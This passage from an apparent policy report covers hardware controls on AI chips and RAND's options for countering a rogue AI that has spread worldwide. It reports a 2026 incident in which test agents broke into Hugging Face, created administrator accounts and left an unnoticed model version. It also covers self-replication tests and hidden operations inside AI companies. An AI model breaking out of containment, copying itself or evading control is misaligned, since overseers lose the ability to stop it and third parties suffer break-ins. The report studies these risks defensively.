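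Lowering the threshold quickly increases the number of harmless customers the check covers. Eight H100s at $4 an hour each cost $768 a day, which is a routine purchase for a start-up or a university department. A check at that level would also catch few determined criminals, since they can use a stolen identity or pay somebody respectable to open the account. It seems more sensible to require a basic identity check for everyone and to look closely only at customers who use hundreds of chips without an obvious business.

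Other governments would have to take part, because a customer refused in Virginia can try a provider abroad. Washington has some influence over them as long as their data centre operators want American chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements under the rule. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would help locate large clusters, but an eight-chip server uses only about 10 kilowatts and could pass for ordinary office equipment.

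### Chips that report their location

Smuggled chips end up in data centres that never file a report, so some members of Congress want the chips themselves to show where they are. One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key locked inside and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds cannot have come from further away than

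*d* = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it might be in Malaysia but can't be in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion could have delayed it. The method also fails if somebody extracts the key, since a machine near the server could then reply in place of a chip in Shanghai.

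The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report chips that were moved or tampered with. The bill is not known to have become law. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location, which suggests that the basic technique is practical when the owner cooperates. The US government has also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). A tracker can show that a crate went to the wrong country, but not how anyone uses the chips once they are installed.

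Neither method would have exposed the rentals that the November rule restricts. Those chips were in Malaysia, where they were supposed to be, while the users were in China. Someone running a stolen copy of a model in an approved data centre would also pass every location check.

### Chips that run only approved models

The most direct way to govern copies through hardware would be to make chips refuse unauthorised weights. In outline, it would work like this:

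1. An authority tests a model, computes a short code from its weights, and signs the code with a secret key.
2. Chip makers build the matching public key into every chip, so that the chip can recognise a genuine signature.
3. When someone loads a model, the chip computes the code again and runs the model only if there is a valid signature.

Changing a single weight changes the code, so a fine-tuned version with its safeguards removed would not run. A stolen copy of an approved model would still run unless the signature also specified which chips could run it. The scheme would also block every harmless derivative until the authority approved it. Civitai's tens of thousands of celebrity models suggest how many applications the authority might receive.

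A harder problem is detecting that a chip is running a model. The chip receives numbers and instructions to multiply them, and the arithmetic is much the same in a weather forecast. Someone could disguise the weights as ordinary data and run the model with their own program. To prevent that, the chip would have to block every unapproved program, as a games console does. Scientists and software companies would then need permission to run their own code, which few would accept. No major AI chip on sale is known to work this way.

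A cruder design switches off the whole chip. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, discusses chips that work only while their owner holds a valid licence, which has to be renewed periodically. The chip doesn't have to recognise the model it is running, and the licence is harder to get round than a software licence key because the owner can't easily make a new chip. An authority could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggler or a hostile data centre, but it would still need some other way to find out that an owner was running a forbidden copy.

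If chips had a remote off switch, anyone who stole the authority's key or took over the authority might be able to shut down hospitals and banks along with the data centres they meant to stop. Foreign customers would have the same complaint the Pentagon made about Claude. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches and argued that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

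The privacy objection is strongest against controls that inspect what a chip is doing. A bank's models contain valuable information, and a hospital's prompts may describe patients. A coarse location check reveals much less, perhaps only which country a chip is in, and could report only once a month. That makes it the easiest of these controls to defend, although it does the least to control individual copies.

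### Chips and models beyond these controls

Chips already in use would lack these features, except perhaps where the maker could add them through an update. Owners who wanted to avoid the controls could refuse the update. A few missing chips are enough to run a model. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting chips to China, which it denies. It bought more than $4.8 billion worth of chips from Nvidia in two years, according to The Tech Portal. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, that is 120,000 chips. If one in a thousand went missing, those 120 chips could run 15 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

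Chinese developers may also have had banned chips for some time. Singh relays a social media claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy. The claim needs better evidence. Some advanced chips go to China legally. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licences for the H200 case by case, provided that the buyer screens its own customers (*News and Updates*, 2026).

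Chips made in other countries are another gap. Malaysia's abandoned plan to run DeepSeek on Huawei hardware showed that running a model doesn't require an American chip. Huawei's chips are slower and harder to obtain in large numbers, which matters a great deal for training a frontier model but much less for running one copy. American controls can reach some chips made abroad with American technology, but Washington would struggle to enforce a location check on a chip that a Chinese company made and installed in China. If the US demands too much from buyers of Nvidia's chips, some will have a reason to switch to Huawei's.

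Even among American products, TPP is a poor guide to which machines can run a copy. It measures speed, but a single user mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights. The main control on chips begins at 4,800 TPP, far above the TPP of the desktop Macs that could hold K3. Extending the controls to machines with large memories would cover machines used by film studios, engineers and owners of expensive home computers.

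Models are also shrinking through compression, distillation and more efficient training. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a task that needs eight H100s today would need only one H100 in three years and would fit on a 32 GB gaming card in about four and a half. If the government lowered its threshold each year to keep up, it would soon have to license gaming computers.

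## RAND's study of a rogue AI: removing copies that no one governs

Controls on chips work through the people who buy or rent them, but a harmful model might run on machines whose owners don't know it is there or refuse to remove it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considered what the United States could do if such a model had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. The paper covers only drastic measures: nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a shutdown of the internet, and software sent to hunt the model down.

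Nobody has publicly documented a model spreading this way. The closest event came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Whether they left ungoverned copies behind depends on where the weights were.

### Where the weights were in the Hugging Face attack

An agent is a program that gives a model a task, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results to the model, and repeats. The commands can run on one machine while the model's weights are on another. If an agent breaks into someone else's server but its model stays on the developer's systems, the agent gets no new commands once the developer stops the model. But if the agent also copies the weights to that server and runs the model there, stopping the developer's copy does not stop the new one.

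OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software, and had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents took passwords, internal data and four private source code collections from Hugging Face.

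OpenAI reports no transfer of weights to outside machines, and the steps it took to contain the agents make sense if the weights had stayed on its own servers. This is OpenAI's account of its own incident. METR's investigation covered the agents' messages and reasoning, but not OpenAI's response.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's systems |
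| 12 July | Many of the agents' test runs end |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down the research model's family and locked its weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI could have stopped its models at any time, but it did not know it needed to until the attack on Hugging Face was over. METR attributes the fall in activity to the runs that ended on 12 July, but does not know why they ended. Hugging Face's staff also detected and stopped the intrusion into their systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. A week later, OpenAI shut down the agents, which were by then active inside its own network and had gained administrator access to a research cluster there.

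Besides stopping the models, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials. OpenAI then moved the saved versions of the research model into restricted storage and deleted the copies from their original locations. The version it found on 29 July had gone unnoticed for six days after the main shutdown, so even a developer searching its own servers may not have a complete list of copies.

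### Whether a model could take its weights with it

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on skills they would need to copy themselves to new machines and keep running there. Success rates in controlled tests rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025, but the institute judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to manage the whole process in real conditions. Agents later broke into a real company's defended systems in the Hugging Face attack, but they did not show that they could set up a working copy of their own model elsewhere.

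Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that catastrophe from a misbehaving AI is speculative, partly because people would test a system in minor roles before trusting it with anything important. The July attack weakens that argument, since nobody had trusted the agents with access to Hugging Face. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards included in the versions its customers use. In a later experiment, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

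Practical difficulties also make a worldwide spread of large models less likely. A large model is slow to transfer and hard to host, and the owner of the chips it runs on may notice that they are in use. These difficulties would not prevent a few copies from running, however.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more worried about copies that stay inside an AI company. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) expected that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company. Whoever controlled the company's servers could stop the operation, but only if they knew about it. A reader of her essay doubted that most of the ways such an operation could lead to an AI takeover would be possible so soon.

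### Nuclear explosions high above the Earth

Vermeer assumes that the rogue AI has already spread around the world, or soon will, and might survive without people to maintain its machines. He chose measures that the United States could take quickly and alone. These criteria exclude cutting power to particular data centres, though he thinks that would usually be the better option if officials knew where the copies were.

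The first option uses the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The pulse creates a sudden voltage in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest it reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

That could destroy small components. A windowless, metal-clad building would weaken the field tenfold, leaving about 50 volts in the same conductor. Data centres may offer considerable protection, and many modern devices have some built-in defence against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

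The pulse is strong over a surprisingly small area. He estimates that one explosion would expose about 100,000 square kilometres to more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Covering all of it would take 1,500 warheads, close to the roughly 1,770 that the Federation of American Scientists estimated the United States had deployed in 2025. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and how much time is unknown.

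The pulse could do enormous harm to people. It might knock out electricity and telephone networks, leaving people less able to fight whatever copies remained. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. The pulse also might not remove every copy, because a spare disk in a metal cabinet could survive and be plugged into a working computer later. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

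### Shutting down the internet

Disconnecting the internet would be meant to stop a model from copying itself further and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three targets:

| Target | Who would have to act | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, which directs traffic between networks | Most of the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States | Traffic through smaller or private networks |
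| The domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses | The 12 operators of its root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Anything that uses numeric addresses or saved records |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

The domain name system is the easiest of the three for the US government to reach, because the only three operators outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Most name lookups would probably start failing about a day after a shutdown, once saved records expired. But software needs names far less than people do, so a model could keep a list of numeric addresses and carry on while most human users were cut off.

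Physical disconnection would be harder to get around. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but he thinks a complete physical shutdown is impossible at short notice.

A partial internet shutdown would slow the spread of a large model more than it would hamper cooperation between existing copies, because on a slow connection the model's weights take days to send, while a short instruction takes a fraction of a second. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and factories. It would not delete any copies, so people would still have to find and remove every one, without the internet to help them coordinate.

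### Sending software after the model

Vermeer's third option is to release programs that spread from machine to machine as the rogue model does. One kind, "digital vermin," would use up the processing power on infected machines, leaving less for the model. The other, "hunter/killer AI," would find and delete the model's copies. It is the only one of his proposals aimed at removing the copies while leaving the machines intact.

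A hunter would need to be good at breaking into computers, including ones whose security the rogue model might have improved. Its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue model might have only the computers it could seize. They would also want to restrict the hunter to keep control of it, but the restrictions might make it too weak to win. A built-in off switch would help people remove the hunter afterwards, but the rogue model might find the switch and use it to shut the hunter down.

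Digital vermin would be much less precise. If a hospital's server held a copy of the model, digital vermin could make the server useless to the hospital as well. Either program would enter computers in other countries without permission, and their governments might reasonably treat this as a cyberattack.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. He suggests that a government could use them first and then restrict the internet, keeping nuclear explosions as a last resort. The tools would have to come before the internet restrictions because they would need the network to spread. He concludes that existing technical measures may not work against a model that has spread worldwide, so it is essential to prevent the spread and to plan with other countries beforehand.

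### How many machines could run it

Vermeer does not estimate how many copies there might be. The number depends mainly on the model's size, and it affects whether any of his options would be worth considering.

In early 2026 the research firm Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 15 million Nvidia H100s. If one copy needs eight H100s, those chips could run at most about 1.9 million copies. A rogue model that seized 1 percent of them unnoticed could run about 19,000. Most of these copies would be in data centres with known owners, who could disconnect the machines without a nuclear explosion or a worldwide internet shutdown.

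A smaller model could run in far more places, including homes and offices like those in the Ollama survey. If a dangerous model could run on one gaming graphics card, disconnecting data centres would leave many copies running. Owners might notice a noisy fan or a slow game but have no reason to suspect that an AI model was the cause.

People can also split a large model across small computers. In Petals, a research project that began in 2022, each volunteer's computer holds part of a model and passes intermediate results over the internet. Petals ran Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at up to about six tokens a second. A rogue model could in principle use hijacked computers this way, but it would be slow. It would also depend on constant communication, so disrupting the internet would impair it much more than it would impair a copy on one server.

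Vermeer's worldwide measures therefore fit a small model better than a large one, although a large one would probably be more dangerous. Neither has to run continuously. Copies stored on disk use no chips and send no network traffic, so an authority could stop every running copy and face the same model again when someone loaded a backup.

### Finding and cleaning infected machines

Cloud companies could act more selectively by searching for unexplained heavy use of chips, checking disks for known weight files and suspending suspicious accounts. Encryption and altered weights would hide some copies from a file search, but running a large model would still take a lot of computing power. Network operators could cut off machines that kept contacting known copies, including machines whose owners refused to help. This would take longer than Vermeer's measures are supposed to, but mistakes would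 affect individual customers instead of whole countries.

Police and security companies have long cleaned up botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. One example involves PlugX, a spying program that the US government attributes to hackers paid by China. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an internet address that an abandoned version of PlugX contacted for commands. About 2.5 million internet addresses contacted it over the next six months.

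The PlugX malware had a built-in command to delete itself. French police and the FBI used it, and by January 2025 the FBI had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine court warrants. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the malware's control server since September 2023, more than ten times the number the FBI cleaned. The exact number still infected is unknown, because some machines use several addresses and others may have been repaired or thrown away. The command could not reach computers that were offline, and infected USB drives could spread the malware again.

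Conficker, a worm that infected several million Windows computers from late 2008, shows how long remaining copies can last. One version generated 50,000 website names a day from which it might collect orders. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage website names worked together to keep the attackers from controlling those names. The attackers eventually abandoned the botnet. Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology reported in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and found no visible effect from national clean-up centres.

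Those leftover machines did little harm because Conficker depended on orders from outside. A copy of an AI model with the right software could choose its next action itself, so taking over a control server might not disable it. It is also unlikely to have a convenient command for deleting itself. Large models are easier to spot than botnet programs, which can be tiny, but removing one may take several steps:

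1. Disconnect the machine, so that the model cannot send itself elsewhere or receive help.
2. Delete the weights, along with any programs and accounts that could bring them back.
3. Repair the weakness that let the model in.
4. Check the backups before reconnecting.

Many home users would need help to do this. If step 3 failed, a surviving copy could infect the machine again. As in the earlier example of 1,000 copies, even a very high success rate would leave some behind.

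### Agreements made before an emergency

Governments would need to know who or what was responsible for an attack before asking others to cut off machines. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about rogue AI agents, participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack. According to RAND, they learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

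Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack only on 20 July, after the two companies compared stolen credentials. This took four days even though both companies had reason to cooperate and neither had to persuade a rival government. If a model's weights had been spreading during that time, each new copy could have made more.

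An agreement made in advance could shorten such delays. Countries could name officials who can order an emergency disconnection, agree on what evidence a request must contain, and give cloud companies a secure way to share signs of infection. They could also agree to warn one another before sending clean-up software across a border. Regular exercises would show whether the countries' emergency contacts could reach the companies that run the machines.

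Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention of 2001 must already keep a contact point open day and night to help one another preserve evidence and locate suspects in ordinary cybercrime cases. But the convention does not oblige them to delete AI models, and neither China nor Russia has joined. A government might also keep a copy because it found the model useful, or because it thought a foreign request to wipe its servers was a trick. Other countries could then block traffic from those servers, but they could remove the copy only with that government's consent or by attacking its machines.
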